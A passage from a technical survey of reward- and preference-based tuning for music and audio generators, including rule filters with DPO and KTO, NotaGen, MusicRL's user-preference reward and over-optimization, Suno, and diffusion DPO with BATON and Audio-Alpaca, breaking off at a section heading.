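In the listening test, 125 people compared eight-second excerpts from RL-Duet and from a model trained only to imitate Bach. RL-Duet won 58.4% of 2,000 votes. Because 20 people heard each pair, the votes cover only about 100 pairs of excerpts, and the result is less certain than it would be with 2,000 different pairs.

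We also can't tell from the test whether learned rewards beat rules. Jiang and colleagues trained a version with some of Sequence Tutor's rules and their original weights, but left it out of the test because its melodies had bizarre rhythms and large leaps. The rules were at a disadvantage in that version, because Jaques and colleagues had tuned the weights for a different setup and the rules didn't account for the human part at all.

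RL-Duet's rewards measure how probable a note would be in a Bach chorale, not how much anyone likes it. The program also had an easier task than a live musician, as Bach's own notes filled the first two bars of its part. *Adaptive Accompaniment with ReaLchords* (2025) calls this unrealistic for playing together in real time. (A later section returns to live accompaniment.)

### Rules as a filter

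Rules are still used in narrower roles. In *Aligning Language Models for Lyric-to-Melody Generation with Rule-Based Musical Constraints*, Meng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) use rules to sort a model's outputs into acceptable and unacceptable ones. The model is a small language model that takes a line of lyrics and writes a melody as a list of syllables, pitches and durations. They first trained it on about 1.3 million pairs of lyrics and melodies in Chinese and English.

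A melody passes if it satisfies five rules:

- A program can parse the output.
- The syllables match the lyrics.
- The share of notes that repeat the previous pitch stays below a threshold.
- Every note has a plausible duration, and the last one is longer.
- All pitches lie in a range that an average person can sing, for example C4 to C6.

The melody C C C D E E F G has seven steps from one note to the next, three of which repeat a pitch, so its repetition share is 43%. The dull C D C D melody has a share of zero and would pass all five rules if its rhythm were reasonable. That melody is less of a problem here than in the points system, because the winners are ordinary outputs of the generator that happened to break no rule, and no melody gains extra credit for being simple. A pass-or-fail test also removes the need to weigh one rule against another, but it rates a melody with one slightly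 low note no higher than gibberish.

Meng and colleagues generated several melodies for each of 20,000 new lyrics. When some of a lyric's melodies passed and others failed, they made preference pairs from them and trained the generator on the pairs with DPO. In about 10% of the data, every melody for a lyric failed, and DPO can't use these cases because there is no winner to put in a pair.

For these, they turned to Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), which Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, developed for language models. It needs only a label of good or bad for each output. The name refers to the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point. Let ρ be log(p_θ(x | c) / p_ref(x | c)), the amount by which tuning has raised the log-probability of output x, and let z be the reference point,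 which is the KL divergence between the tuned and reference models. With equal weights for good and bad outputs, the losses are

good output: 1 − σ(β(ρ − z))

bad output: 1 − σ(β(z − ρ))

For a bad melody with β = 0.1 and z = 0, the loss is 0.5 at the start of training, when ρ is 0. Once the generator has made the melody about 22,000 times less likely, ρ is −10 and the loss is 0.27. At ρ = −50 the loss is 0.007, and training barely lowers the melody's probability any further. The reference point z discourages crude changes, because if the generator raises the probability of good outputs by moving far from the reference model in general, z rises too and cancels the gain.

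Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO matched or beat DPO on language models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. On one model, KTO still beat DPO after they discarded 90% of the good examples. Meng and colleagues give KTO no good examples at all and leave out the reference point. This training lowers the probability of the failures without specifying what should replace them, which may be why Meng and colleagues run DPO first.

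On new lyrics, the model broke each of the five rules much less often. Its melodies also became more similar to those people had written for the same lyrics. In Chinese, the similarity of pitch distributions rose from 27.0% to 30.8% with DPO alone and to 33.9% with both stages. The English gain was smaller, from 30.4% to 32.4%.

Ten volunteers with musical backgrounds gave the tuned model a mean opinion score (MOS) of 3.42. The best competing system scored 3.26 and the human melodies 3.50. Meng and colleagues call this nearly human quality, but they report no margin of error, and human melodies scored only 3.50, which leaves little room for differences. They also didn't ask the volunteers to rate the untuned model, so we don't know how much the rules contributed to the score.

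Tuning a model with a reward or preference pairs makes rule violations less likely but does not prevent them. *Melodic Line Generation with RNNs, RL and CP* (2022) therefore combines RL Tuner with constraint programming, a technique that finds only solutions that satisfy every stated condition. A simpler option is to block forbidden notes during generation, as *SymphonyGen* (He, Nan and colleagues, 2026) does for pitches outside an instrument's range.

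### Closeness to a repertoire

Developers can reward a generator for resembling music they consider good, instead of writing down what makes music good. *NotaGen* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) did this for classical sheet music with a method called CLaMP-DPO. Each prompt names a period, a composer and an instrumentation, such as Baroque, Bach and keyboard. CLaMP 2, an embedding model for written music, turns every real piece that matches the prompt into a vector. A generated piece's score is the cosine similarity between its vector and the average vector of the real pieces.

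In each round, NotaGen generated about 100 pieces for each of 112 prompts. Wang and colleagues took the top 10% by score as winners and the bottom 10% as losers, paired them at random, and trained on the pairs with DPO. The winners were becoming less probable along with the losers, a known weakness of the DPO loss, so they added a penalty for this. After three rounds, the average score had risen from 0.570 to 0.730, compared with 0.792 for real pieces. A classifier recognized the requested instrumentation in 94.6% of outputs, up from 78.5%.

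They also applied the method to two other symbolic models. In blind comparisons by students and staff of music colleges, each of the three models received more votes after tuning than before, but human compositions still beat all of them.

The score misses some obvious faults. For MuPT, one of the other models, the score rose from 0.515 to 0.674 while the share of bars with misaligned durations rose from 0.8% to 4.7%. Wang and colleagues warn that the score is unreliable for badly formed pieces. They also suggest a separate check for plagiarism, since a copy of a real piece would score well.

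Averaging the real pieces causes another problem, because a bland mixture can outscore all of them. If half of a composer's works lie 38 degrees to one side of the average vector and half lie 38 degrees to the other, each real work scores cos 38°, or 0.79, while a mixture of the two groups could score a perfect 1. The score also rates each piece separately, so it would not fall if the generator wrote nearly the same piece every time.

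SymphonyGen, which writes orchestral music from an outline of the harmony, takes its reward from the sound instead of the score. A synthesizer plays each generated piece, and CLaMP 3, a later embedding model that also accepts audio, compares the audio with the average of just five tracks of cinematic game music. For training, He and colleagues used GRPO on groups of 32 pieces that shared a harmony outline. Similarity to the five tracks rose from 0.589 to 0.726, and dissonance fell by almost half. The generator made the music cleaner partly by cutting the average number of instrumental tracks playing at once from 15.4 to 6.0, compared with 10.8 in the training data.

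To fix this, He and colleagues added a handwritten bonus for the number of active tracks, 0.2 × tanh(tracks / 4), which raised the average to 7.8 tracks. The bonus levels off quickly, so going from 6 tracks to 15 adds less than 0.02 to the reward. This may be why most of the lost tracks didn't return. Even so, some listeners found the new orchestration too full.

In the main listening test, which used the version without the bonus, 22 listeners without a musical background gave SymphonyGen 3.55 out of 5 for preference, significantly above the next-best generator's 2.82. The 10 musically educated listeners gave it 3.10 against 3.00, a difference that could easily be chance. These scores can't show how much the reward helped, because SymphonyGen also filtered its harmony outlines and suppressed dissonant notes during generation, and nobody rated a version without reinforcement learning.

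## What did MusicRL learn from 300,000 user choices?

Google DeepMind used 300,000 choices by users of a public website to train a reward model that predicts which of two clips a person will prefer. The model is right only 60% of the time, but tuning a generator with it still helped. When paid listeners compared clips from the tuned and original generators and had a preference, they chose the tuned generator's clip 74% of the time. It is harder to tell why users preferred the clips they did, though Cideron and colleagues draw some conclusions.

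Among music generators tuned on human feedback, MusicRL, which came out in February 2024, was new in working with audio and in getting large-scale feedback from people who were using a generator for their own purposes. Its paper calls it the first music generator tuned on human feedback, which is slightly too strong. *GPT 2 preference learning* describes an earlier experiment with GPT-2, a language model that can write music as text, in which tuning on human ratings seemed to work better for music than for poetry.

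### Two clips and a trophy

MusicRL started from MusicLM, a Google model that generates music from a text prompt. Google offered MusicLM to the public through AI Test Kitchen, a website for trying experimental models. Users wrote a prompt or picked a suggested one and got two 20-second clips. They could then give one clip a trophy.

Cideron and colleagues kept only the choices of users who had listened to both clips, which left 300,000 preference pairs. Awarding the trophy was optional, so users who found the clips equally good or equally bad could move on without choosing.

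The website didn't tell users what to listen for. Cideron and colleagues wanted users to express their overall taste, and asking them to consider the melody, for example, would have given it more weight in their choices. The drawback is that nobody knows why a user gave a particular clip a trophy. Herremans and Roy write that users judged overall quality, musical coherence and text adherence, but this doesn't match MusicRL's own description. It sounds more like the task of the paid raters who tested the finished models.

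### Users and paid raters

Most preference data for other kinds of generators came from paid raters. Cideron and colleagues describe two ways in which raters differ from users.

Developers often hire raters through crowdsourcing services with a worldwide workforce, which creates a population gap: the raters may live in different countries from the product's users and may have grown up with different music. There is also a motivation gap, because users are curious about the clip while raters are doing a job. Raters need instructions to rate consistently, and those instructions can bias the result.

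User choices are also cheaper than comparisons by raters, because a public service collects them as a by-product. Developers have to pay raters for each comparison, and the resulting datasets often contain fewer than 100,000 comparisons.

These are good reasons to ask users if the aim is to please them. Cideron and colleagues also say that their dataset minimizes the biases that often come with human raters. This claim overlooks the users' own biases. People who try an experimental Google website are not a random sample of listeners, and the paper doesn't break them down by age, country or musical background. Someone playing with a demo may also choose a surprising clip that they wouldn't want to hear twice.

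### Three rewards

MusicLM generates semantic tokens, which keep the music coherent over longer stretches, and acoustic tokens, which carry the detail needed to reconstruct the sound. The original MusicLM produced them in separate stages. For MusicRL, Cideron and colleagues used a version in which one network alternates between semantic tokens and coarse acoustic tokens, so that tuning on a reward can change both at once. A separate model, SoundStorm, adds the fine acoustic detail and is not tuned.

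They scored the output of this network with three rewards.

The MuLan score measures how well the music matches its text prompt, using the cosine similarity between their embeddings. The embedding model, MuLan, was trained on 10-second music clips and loosely matching text, so Cideron and colleagues split each 30-second output into three pieces and averaged the scores.

The second reward is a predictor of acoustic quality, trained on 20-second clips of human recordings and MusicLM output. Three raters scored each clip from 1 to 5.

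The third, the user-preference model, takes the prompt and a clip's audio tokens and outputs a score. Cideron and colleagues trained it on the users' choices with the Bradley–Terry loss. It did no better than chance when they started from random weights, so they started from the weights of MusicLM, which had already learned how tokens combine into music. They used 285,000 pairs for training and kept 15,000 for testing. Training took 10,000 steps with 32 pairs each, so they used each pair only about once. The trained model gave the higher score to the clip the user had chosen in 60% of the test pairs.

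The last two rewards work on 20-second clips. For a 30-second output, Cideron and colleagues averaged the scores for the first 20 and last 20 seconds, which counts the middle ten seconds twice. None of the rewards covers the whole output at once, so a clip that starts as a waltz and ends as techno might score almost as well as one that stays in the same style.

### Is 60% accuracy any good?

To find out how predictable the choices were, members of the MusicRL team listened to 156 of the pairs and picked their own winners. They matched the users' choices 60% of the time, the same rate as the reward model. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about 8 points either way. Cideron and colleagues cite 73% to 77% agreement among people comparing text summaries, and they take the lower agreement on music as a sign of how subjective music is.

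The reward model did as well as a person, but it may still have had more to learn. A model can do better than a person because it can learn what most people like, while a person chooses by their own taste.

If the same share q of people preferred the more popular clip in every pair, two people chosen at random would agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². This is 60% when q is about 72%, and a model that always picked the more popular clip would then be right about 72% of the time. But two people would also agree 60% of the time if everyone preferred the same clip in 20% of pairs and opinion was evenly split in the rest. In that case, even a perfect model would be right only 60% of the time. If the team's taste was typical of the users', the best possible accuracy was between 60% and 72%, so the reward model may have reached its limit or been up to 12 points short of it.

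A reward with 60% accuracy can still be useful for training. Its errors largely cancel out over thousands of updates if they vary from clip to clip, but not if they are always in the same direction.

### The training objective

Cideron and colleagues combined REINFORCE with a KL penalty. Write a_t for the token at step t, s_t for the tokens before it, R for the reward of the finished clip and V(s_t) for the baseline. Training maximizes

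(1 − α) · Σ log p_θ(a_t | s_t) · (R − V(s_t)) − α · Σ KL(p_θ(· | s_t) ‖ p_ref(· | s_t))

Both sums are over the tokens of the clip. The ratio α / (1 − α) corresponds to β in the first section, so α = 0.5 gives β = 1, and α = 0.1 gives β ≈ 0.11.

The baseline is a second network that starts from MusicLM's weights and learns to minimize (R − V(s_t))². It predicts the reward from the unfinished clip, which makes it possible to assign credit to particular tokens. Suppose a clip earns a reward of 0.8. If the baseline predicted 0.6 before the first token, the update for that token has a weight of 0.2. If the prediction had risen to 0.78 by the halfway point, the next token gets a weight of only 0.02. Most of the credit goes to the early tokens, which made the good result likely. GRPO, in its usual form, gives every token in a clip the same advantage.

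The training data for this stage consisted only of prompts, and MusicLM generated all the audio, so no recorded music was used. About 4 million of the prompts were sentences describing 150,000 popular songs, written by LaMDA, a Google language model. The rest were about 59,000 sentences and tags from MusicCaps, a collection of music captions, and the 300,000 prompts from users. If each prompt is equally likely to be used in training, only about 7% of those used come from users.

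Cideron and colleagues tuned several versions. MusicRL-R uses both the MuLan score and the quality score. They rescaled quality from 1–5 to 0–1 because the combination worked best when the two rewards were on the same scale. MusicRL-U uses only the user-preference model. For MusicRL-RU, they tuned the finished MusicRL-R further with the user-preference model.

### What the raters preferred

The researchers wrote 101 prompts for the listening test, covering many genres, from "a gregorian chant" to aggressive bagpipes over punk. The raters were fluent in written English and had listened to varied styles of music for more than six years. Each rater heard two clips from different models for the same prompt and gave each clip a single score from 1 to 5, based on text adherence, acoustic quality and overall appeal. Three raters judged each pair, giving 303 ratings per comparison of two models.

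MusicRL-R won 65% of its ratings against MusicLM, tied 22.1% and lost 12.9%. The published win rate leaves out the ties:

65 / (65 + 12.9) = 83%

The ratings were 197 wins, 67 ties and 39 losses. Counting each tie as half a win would make the win rate 76%.

The table below gives the win rates over MusicLM along with the scores the models reached in training:

| Model | Reward | Predicted quality (1 to 5) | MuLan score | Win rate over MusicLM |
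|---|---|---|---|---|
| MusicLM | none | 3.5 | 0.58 | – |
| MusicRL-Quality | quality | 4.6 | 0.61 | not tested |
| MusicRL-MuLan | MuLan | 4.1 | 0.71 | not tested |
| MusicRL-R | quality and MuLan | 4.4 | 0.71 | 83% |
| MusicRL-U | user preference | 4.0 | 0.55 | 74% |
| MusicRL-RU | the same as R, then user preference | slightly above R | slightly below R | 87% |

Raters who compared MusicRL-R and MusicRL-U directly rated them about even, and both averaged 3.54 over the whole test, although MusicRL-R did better against MusicLM. MusicLM averaged 3.07 and MusicRL-RU 3.82. Training MusicRL-U on the 300,000 choices therefore improved ratings about as much as training MusicRL-R with a text-matching model and a quality predictor, neither of which used any feedback from users.

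MusicRL-RU beat MusicRL-R with a win rate of 66%, which is the best evidence that the user choices contain information missing from the two rewards used to train MusicRL-R. MusicRL-RU had more training, but that probably doesn't explain the win rate. Cideron and colleagues trained MusicRL-R for 20,000 steps and selected the version from step 10,000 after looking at the scores and listening to the output. They evidently found that more training on the same two rewards didn't help, while another 1,000 steps on the user-preference reward did.

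MusicRL-RU also beat MusicRL-U, with a win rate of 62%. Cideron and colleagues report that all these wins are statistically significant. The total number of wins implies that 27% of all ratings in the test were ties. If ties were as common in this comparison, about 220 ratings had a winner, which gives a 95% interval of about 56% to 68%. The true interval is probably wider, because the ratings cover only 101 pairs of clips.

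### Pushing a reward too far

Each reward was only useful up to a point. When Cideron and colleagues tuned MusicLM on the quality score alone, the user-preference score rose at first but began to fall after 10,000 steps. When they tuned on the user-preference score for too long, the MuLan score dropped sharply. In both cases, the problem showed up in a reward that wasn't used in that training run. Checking such a reward is a simple way to get a warning, but it only shows that two models disagree, and the raters didn't hear these versions.

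The generator over-optimized the user-preference reward in fewer than 2,000 steps, whereas it took about 10,000 steps to get the full benefit of the other two rewards. This is probably because a reward model with 60% accuracy has many errors to exploit. The difference also explains why Cideron and colleagues tuned MusicRL-RU in two stages. They tried training on all three rewards at once, but it worked less well, presumably because the generator over-optimized the user-preference reward before it finished learning from the others. With two stages, they could stop the second one early. They also measured the KL penalty in the second stage from MusicRL-R instead of MusicLM, which helps preserve the gains from the first.

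The user-preference model's scores are also too optimistic. Tuning MusicRL-U on them raised its average score from −1.5 to more than 1.5. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a clip that scores 3 points higher should win 95% of the time, but MusicRL-U's win rate with raters was only 74%. The comparison is rough because the raters were not the users, and they heard the version from step 2,000 of a 5,000-step run, which may not have had the highest score. But over-optimization would produce a gap in this direction.

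### Did users care about the prompt?

Cideron and colleagues also used the data to study what users had paid attention to. When they retrained the user-preference model without the text of the prompts, its accuracy hardly changed. They also found that the clip with the higher MuLan score was the one the user had chosen in 51.6% of the 15,000 test pairs, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. The margin of error is about 0.8 points, so the effect is probably real but tiny. They conclude that text adherence was not a primary driver of preference in their experiment.

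This may be true, but the evidence for it is weak. Both clips in a pair came from the same model and the same prompt, so they often matched the prompt about equally well. When they did, users had to choose between them for other reasons.

Suppose one clip clearly misses the prompt in 10% of pairs, and users always reject it. In the other 90%, the clips match equally well and the MuLan score is no better than chance at picking the winner. MuLan is an imperfect measure, so suppose it identifies the bad match in 70% of the cases where there is one. The clip with the higher MuLan score would then win in

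0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 70% = 52%

of pairs. That is almost exactly what Cideron and colleagues found, even though these imaginary users never accept a clip that misses the prompt. (A later section looks at how well embedding similarity measures the match between text and sound.)

Removing the text is not a decisive test either, because the two clips can reveal a lot about the prompt they share. If both are slow piano pieces and one has a burst of drums, a model could infer that the drums are a mistake without the prompt. A model with 60% accuracy is also only ten points above chance, so it had little accuracy to lose.

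Some users probably cared less about the prompt than a paying customer would, particularly those who picked a suggested prompt. To find out, we would need pairs that differ in text adherence. A website could show users one clip made from their prompt and another made from a slightly altered prompt, without telling them which was which. If they still chose at random, adherence wouldn't matter to them.

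The reward model learns little about text adherence whether users don't care about the prompt or just had too few chances to show that they do. MusicRL-U's MuLan score fell from 0.58 to 0.55, and MusicRL-RU's is high only because its first training stage rewarded the MuLan score directly.

### Quality, musicality and everything else

Users chose the clip with the higher predicted quality in 53.3% of the test pairs. Cideron and colleagues see this as evidence that acoustic quality matters more than text adherence but is not the only factor. The same objection applies, since two clips from one model tend to have similar sound quality.

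Other results in the paper suggest that quality played a larger part. Tuning on the users' choices raised predicted quality from 3.5 to 4.0, nearly half the gain from tuning on the quality reward itself. Cideron and colleagues write in one place that user feedback particularly improves audio quality, but elsewhere call the improvement marginal. Half a point is substantial on a scale from 1 to 5, and it is similar to the difference in average rating between MusicLM and MusicRL-U.

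They also trained user-preference models on shorter excerpts, reasoning that sound quality stays fairly constant within a clip, so a few seconds should be enough to judge it. Accuracy fell from 60% to 56% with 3 to 5 seconds of audio, which suggests that users also responded to something that takes longer to hear, perhaps the development of a melody or a steady rhythm. The short excerpts could also have missed a single burst of noise that affected users' choices.

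The full model beat chance (50%) by ten percentage points, and a model that had only a few seconds of audio still beat chance by six. Much of what the model could predict about users' taste therefore depended on qualities that can be heard in a few seconds, such as the genre, the instruments and how clean the recording was.

Cideron and colleagues write in their introduction that user preferences strongly correlate with musicality, but they never measured musicality. They measured two other things, found that neither predicted the choices well, and attributed what was left unexplained to musicality. But the unexplained part also includes random choices, differences in loudness, any habit of favouring the first clip, and errors in the two measures. People plausibly choose music partly because it is good, but we can't determine how much from the ablations.

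### Old clips and different judges

The users compared clips from an earlier version of MusicLM than the one Cideron and colleagues tuned, and tuning moved the generator even further from those clips. The user-preference model therefore had to score kinds of output that its training choices didn't cover, and it is least reliable on such output. To address this, Cideron and colleagues suggest releasing the tuned generator to the public, collecting new choices and repeating the process. They also suggest reducing noise by keeping only the choices users seemed sure of, and training reward models for individual users.

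"MusicRL" acknowledges another limitation: selected raters, not users, judged the result. The paper argues that raters are a poor substitute for users, but it had to rely on raters to show that learning from users had worked. The improvement carried over to this different group of listeners, which is encouraging because it means MusicRL-U didn't just learn the quirks of AI Test Kitchen's visitors. But the raters, unlike the users, were told to consider text adherence, and this may have put MusicRL-U at a disadvantage. We still don't know whether the users would have noticed an improvement.

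### Who else trains on users' choices?

Suno has since confirmed that it learns from users' preferences, but it has published very little about how. Like AI Test Kitchen, it generates two versions of each song. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno launches v6 AI music models* (2026) reports that Suno uses "signals" about which version a user preferred to learn what people are likely to enjoy. In Sequoia Capital's podcast *Suno's Mikey Shulman*, Suno's chief executive says the company collects preference data and uses reinforcement learning to align its models with users' taste. He adds that Suno could not have developed some of its techniques without data on this scale.

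Suno hasn't disclosed the number of choices, the training method, the accuracy of any reward model or the result of a listening test. The number of choices could be very large. Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026) reports that more than 100 million people have used the service. If 1% of them had each made one usable choice, Suno would have more than three times MusicRL's 300,000.

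We don't know exactly what the signals are either. Suno's *Privacy Notice* (2024) states that the company logs playback, downloads, "likes" and comments, and that it may use some of this information to train its models. These signals show preference less directly than a trophy does. A user may download a song because it is the better version or because it is the right length for a video, and a song may play for a long time only because the user left the room.

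Suno's descriptions of its data are also hard to reconcile. It told Music Business Worldwide that the user data behind v6, its latest generation of models, are preference data, not audio that users uploaded. But its *CA AB 2013 Disclosure*, a statement about training data, lists both user activity and user "Content" as sources, and the privacy notice defines Content to include recordings and uploads. The disclosure covers Suno's models in general, so both statements could be true if v6 is an exception.

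Suno may have the same problem with outdated feedback as MusicRL. Suno trained v6 from scratch on different music than it used for earlier models, but Axios reports that it carried over what it had learned about preferences from those models. Some of what it learned will still apply, but some may concern faults that v6 doesn't have.

MusicRL had no flattery problem, since a song can't mislead anyone by being too enjoyable, but its user-preference reward still went wrong within 2,000 steps. This gives some reason to doubt the podcast interviewer's suggestion that a music company can use preference data more aggressively than chatbot makers, who have to worry about models that flatter their users. Shulman agrees completely with the interviewer.

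Shulman also says that preference tests poorly predict how well a new model will do. Two models might each beat their predecessors by 10% or 15% in such tests, yet users might like one much more than the other. He gives no data, but the point is relevant to MusicRL too. Its win rate over MusicLM measures which of two clips people choose when they have to compare them, and few people use a music generator that way for long.

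Suno has also introduced a form of personalization, which Cideron and colleagues had proposed. *Introducing v5.5* (2026) describes My Taste, a feature that tracks a user's favourite genres and moods and applies them when the user clicks the Magic Wand button. The announcement doesn't mention retraining the generator for each user, so the feature may only change the prompt.

Most other developers still collect judgments specially for the purpose, as in *WanSong v1.0 Technical Report*, or use automatic scores. *Qwen-Music Technical Report* (2026) describes a test by 50 professional raters with music-making experience. *MR-FlowDPO* justifies its use of automatic rewards partly by the amount of human annotation MusicRL needed. The objection is fair for a research group, but less so for a company with a popular product, whose users provide the annotations for free.

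Researchers without a popular product have far less user feedback to work with. The system in *Improving AI-generated music with user-guided training* (2025) asks a user for up to three songs and generates new music from them. Its reward combines the new music's similarity to those songs with the user's rating and listening time. In *Music Generation using Human-In-The-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2025), ratings rose as training progressed, but only 13 people took part. Researchers can also use the public votes from Kim and colleagues' Music Arena, but in its first ten months it collected only about 1% as many comparisons as MusicRL.

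## How does a diffusion model learn from preferred and rejected sounds?

A diffusion model learns from a preference pair by improving its noise removal, relative to the reference model, more on the preferred clip than on the rejected one. This method modifies DPO because the ordinary DPO loss requires the probability of a finished clip, which takes a lot of computation to calculate with a diffusion model.

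Wallace and colleagues developed the modified form for image generators in 2023. *Tango 2* (Majumder, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) applied it to an audio model that generates everyday sounds, such as a man talking over a sewing machine.

### From finished clips to noise errors

A diffusion model starts from pure noise, h_N, and removes it in N steps, through h_{N−1}, h_{N−2} and so on, to the clean latent h_0. Many paths can end at the same h_0, and the probability of the clip is the total probability of all those paths, which is infeasible to compute for real audio.

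A single path is much easier, because its probability is a product over the steps:

p_θ(path | c) = p(h_N) · p_θ(h_{N−1} | h_N, c) · … · p_θ(h_0 | h_1, c)

The derivation therefore applies the reward and the KL penalty to whole paths. The exact solution from the first section keeps its form, and Z(c) cancels as before. The loss for one pair becomes

−log σ(β · mean[log(p_θ(winner's path) / p_ref(winner's path)) − log(p_θ(loser's path) / p_ref(loser's path))])

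The mean over the paths that could have led to the two clips is inside the logarithm, so calculating it directly would need many complete paths for every update. Jensen's inequality avoids this. Because −log σ is convex, its value at an average is never higher than the average of its values. For example, two paths with logits of 2 and −1 have an average logit of 0.5, which gives a loss of 0.47, while their separate losses average 0.72. Training can minimize the average of the separate losses, which is an upper bound on the intended loss, and estimate it from one random path at a time. *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) describes the same bound. The inequality also applies within a path, because the path's log-ratio is N times the mean over its N steps, so one randomly chosen step is enough for the estimate.

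We still don't know which noisy latents the model passed through on the way to a given clip, and *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024) notes that sampling them is intractable. The method replaces them with latents made by adding noise to the finished clip:

h_n = √a_n · h_0 + √(1 − a_n) · ε

Here ε is random noise, and a_n falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as n increases. Diffusion models already train on latents made this way. A variant called D3PO uses the noisy latents from the generation process instead.

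Finally, the probabilities turn into errors. Each denoising step draws from a bell curve whose centre depends on the noise the network predicts. The log-probability of a point under a bell curve is a constant minus a multiple of its squared distance from the centre. The constants cancel between the tuned and reference models, which leaves a difference between their squared errors in predicting ε. If E is this squared error, the final loss is

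−log σ(−W · [(E_θ(winner) − E_ref(winner)) − (E_θ(loser) − E_ref(loser))])

The total weight W combines β, the number of steps and a factor for the noise level. For each update, the training program picks a noise level, adds that much noise to both clips, runs both models on each clip and compares the four errors.

### The winner can get worse

Suppose W is 2,000 and the reference model's error is 0.5000 on both clips. The table shows the loss before tuning and for two possible results of tuning:

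| | Error on the winner | Error on the loser | Logit | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 0.5000 | 0.5000 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Winner improves | 0.4998 | 0.5001 | 0.6 | 0.44 |
| Both get worse | 0.5002 | 0.5005 | 0.6 | 0.44 |

In the second row, the bracket is −0.0002 − 0.0001 = −0.0003, and multiplying by −2,000 gives 0.6. In the third row, the bracket is 0.0002 − 0.0005, which is also −0.0003. The loss is the same in both rows, even though in the third the model has become worse at denoising the preferred clip.

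The weight has to be large because the errors change so little. With a weight of 0.1, they would have to change 20,000 times as much to produce the same logit.

In *Diffusion-SDPO*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) observed this problem in Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator. During standard diffusion DPO, the errors on winners and losers both tended to rise while the gap between them widened, and image quality could deteriorate. The same network denoises both images, so a change that increases its error on the loser can also increase its error on the winner.

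For example, a network might have two adjustable weights. Raising the first by one small unit raises the winner's error by 1 and the loser's by 2. Raising the second by one unit raises only the loser's error, by 1. DPO adds the change that lowers the winner's error (−1 to the first weight) to the change that raises the loser's (+2 to the first and +1 to the second). Both weights therefore go up by 1, which raises the loser's error by 3 but also raises the winner's by 1.

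Fu and colleagues reduce the loser's part of the update until the winner's error no longer rises. In the example, halving it leaves the first weight unchanged and raises the second by 0.5, so only the loser's error increases. Their guarantee that the winner's error won't rise holds only for exact gradients and very small steps. Their practical version uses an approximation that takes less computation and adds a safety margin, so a rise is less likely but still possible.

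### BATON: yes or no

In *BATON*, released two months before Tango 2, Liao, Han and colleagues (2024) used human judgments to tune a diffusion model without DPO. They started from TANGO, an open model that generates ten-second sounds and is also the basis of Tango 2. They wanted to stop TANGO from leaving out sounds mentioned in the caption and from producing sounds in the wrong order.

GPT-4 combined common sound labels into captions such as "A baby cries while waves crash onto the shore", and Liao and colleagues reworded some of them by hand. TANGO generated five clips for each of the 962 captions, or 4,810 in total. Annotators answered yes or no for 2,763 of these clips and could skip unclear cases. They answered no for 28.4% of the clips judged on whether every sound was present and for 59.4% of those judged on the order of the sounds.

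A yes-or-no label suits these faults better than it would suit musicality, because whether a dog barks before a door slams has a definite answer. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that subjective qualities would need more informative feedback.

They trained a reward model on the labels to predict the chance of a yes, using the text and audio encoders from CLAP. Fine-tuning then used a weighted form of the ordinary diffusion loss:

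R · (noise error on a generated clip) + 0.5 · (noise error on a clip from TANGO's original training data)

R is the human label or the reward model's prediction. A clip with a reward of 0.9 counts nine times as much as one with a reward of 0.1. A bad clip therefore has little influence on training, whereas DPO uses it as an example of what to avoid. The second term keeps the model from overfitting to a small dataset.

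Forty listeners rated the results from 1 to 5. The average rating for matching the caption rose from 3.83 to 4.41 on captions that tested the order of sounds, and from 3.70 to 4.42 on captions that tested whether every sound was present. Ratings of sound quality rose by about half a point in both tests, although the annotators had labelled only how well the clips matched their captions. Listeners may hear a clip with a missing sound as lower in quality even when they rate quality separately.

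Liao and colleagues also checked whether the extra training data alone could explain the improvement. On the order captions, the CLAP score rose from 35.9% to 37.5% when they trained on all the clips without the labels or rewards, and to 41.9% when they included the labels and rewards, so most of the gain came from the feedback. Human labels alone and the reward model's labels alone each gave 38.8%, so having the reward model label clips that people hadn't judged helped.

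### Audio-Alpaca: 15,025 pairs and no listeners

Human labels are slow to collect, so Majumder and colleagues built their preference dataset, Audio-Alpaca, automatically. They took captions from AudioCaps, a collection of captioned sound recordings, and used TANGO to generate all the clips.

Some pairs came from clips generated from the same caption. Each of 14,000 varied captions was used to generate four clips, either with 5, 25, 50 and 100 denoising steps or with 50 steps for all four. The clip with the highest CLAP score became the winner, and each of the other three could be a loser.

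For others, GPT-4 changed the caption, for example from "People cheering and race cars racing by" to "Crowd applauding and bicycles speeding past". TANGO then generated one clip from each version, and the clip from the original caption became the winner and the other the loser. The training data paired both clips with the original caption, so the model learned that the sound of bicycles doesn't fit a caption about race cars.

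GPT-4 also altered captions that contained words such as "before" or "then". It changed "A man is speaking then a sewing machine briefly turns on and off" to "A sewing machine briefly starts, then a man begins speaking." Some alterations replaced a sound instead of changing the order.

Majumder and colleagues then kept only the pairs that passed score thresholds under two versions of CLAP. The winner had to score at least 0.45 and the loser at least 0.40 under the first version, with a gap of 0.05 to 0.35 between them. The minimums under the second version were 0.60 and 0, with a gap of 0.08 to 0.70. The lower limit on the gap removed pairs that were too similar. The upper limit and the loser's minimum score removed pairs with a loser so poor that the model would learn little from it about subtle mistakes.

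| How the two clips differ | Pairs kept | Average CLAP score, winner | Average CLAP score, loser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of denoising steps | 3,004 | 0.645 | 0.447 |
| Random noise only | 2,725 | 0.647 | 0.494 |
| Altered content in the caption | 4,544 | 0.641 | 0.425 |
| Altered events or order in the caption | 4,752 | 0.649 | 0.458 |

No human chose between these clips. The "preferences" in the 5,729 pairs from repeated sampling are entirely CLAP's rankings. The other 9,296 pairs have some additional support, because the loser came from a caption that was deliberately wrong, but this support is weak if the generator ignores the difference between captions. BATON's annotators found that TANGO got the order wrong in most of the clips they checked for it. Given a caption and its reversed version, TANGO could easily produce the same order twice, or even get both captions wrong and make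 the supposed loser the better match. Only the CLAP filter could then remove the pair. (The next section looks at how good a judge CLAP is.)

### Did Tango 2 sound better?

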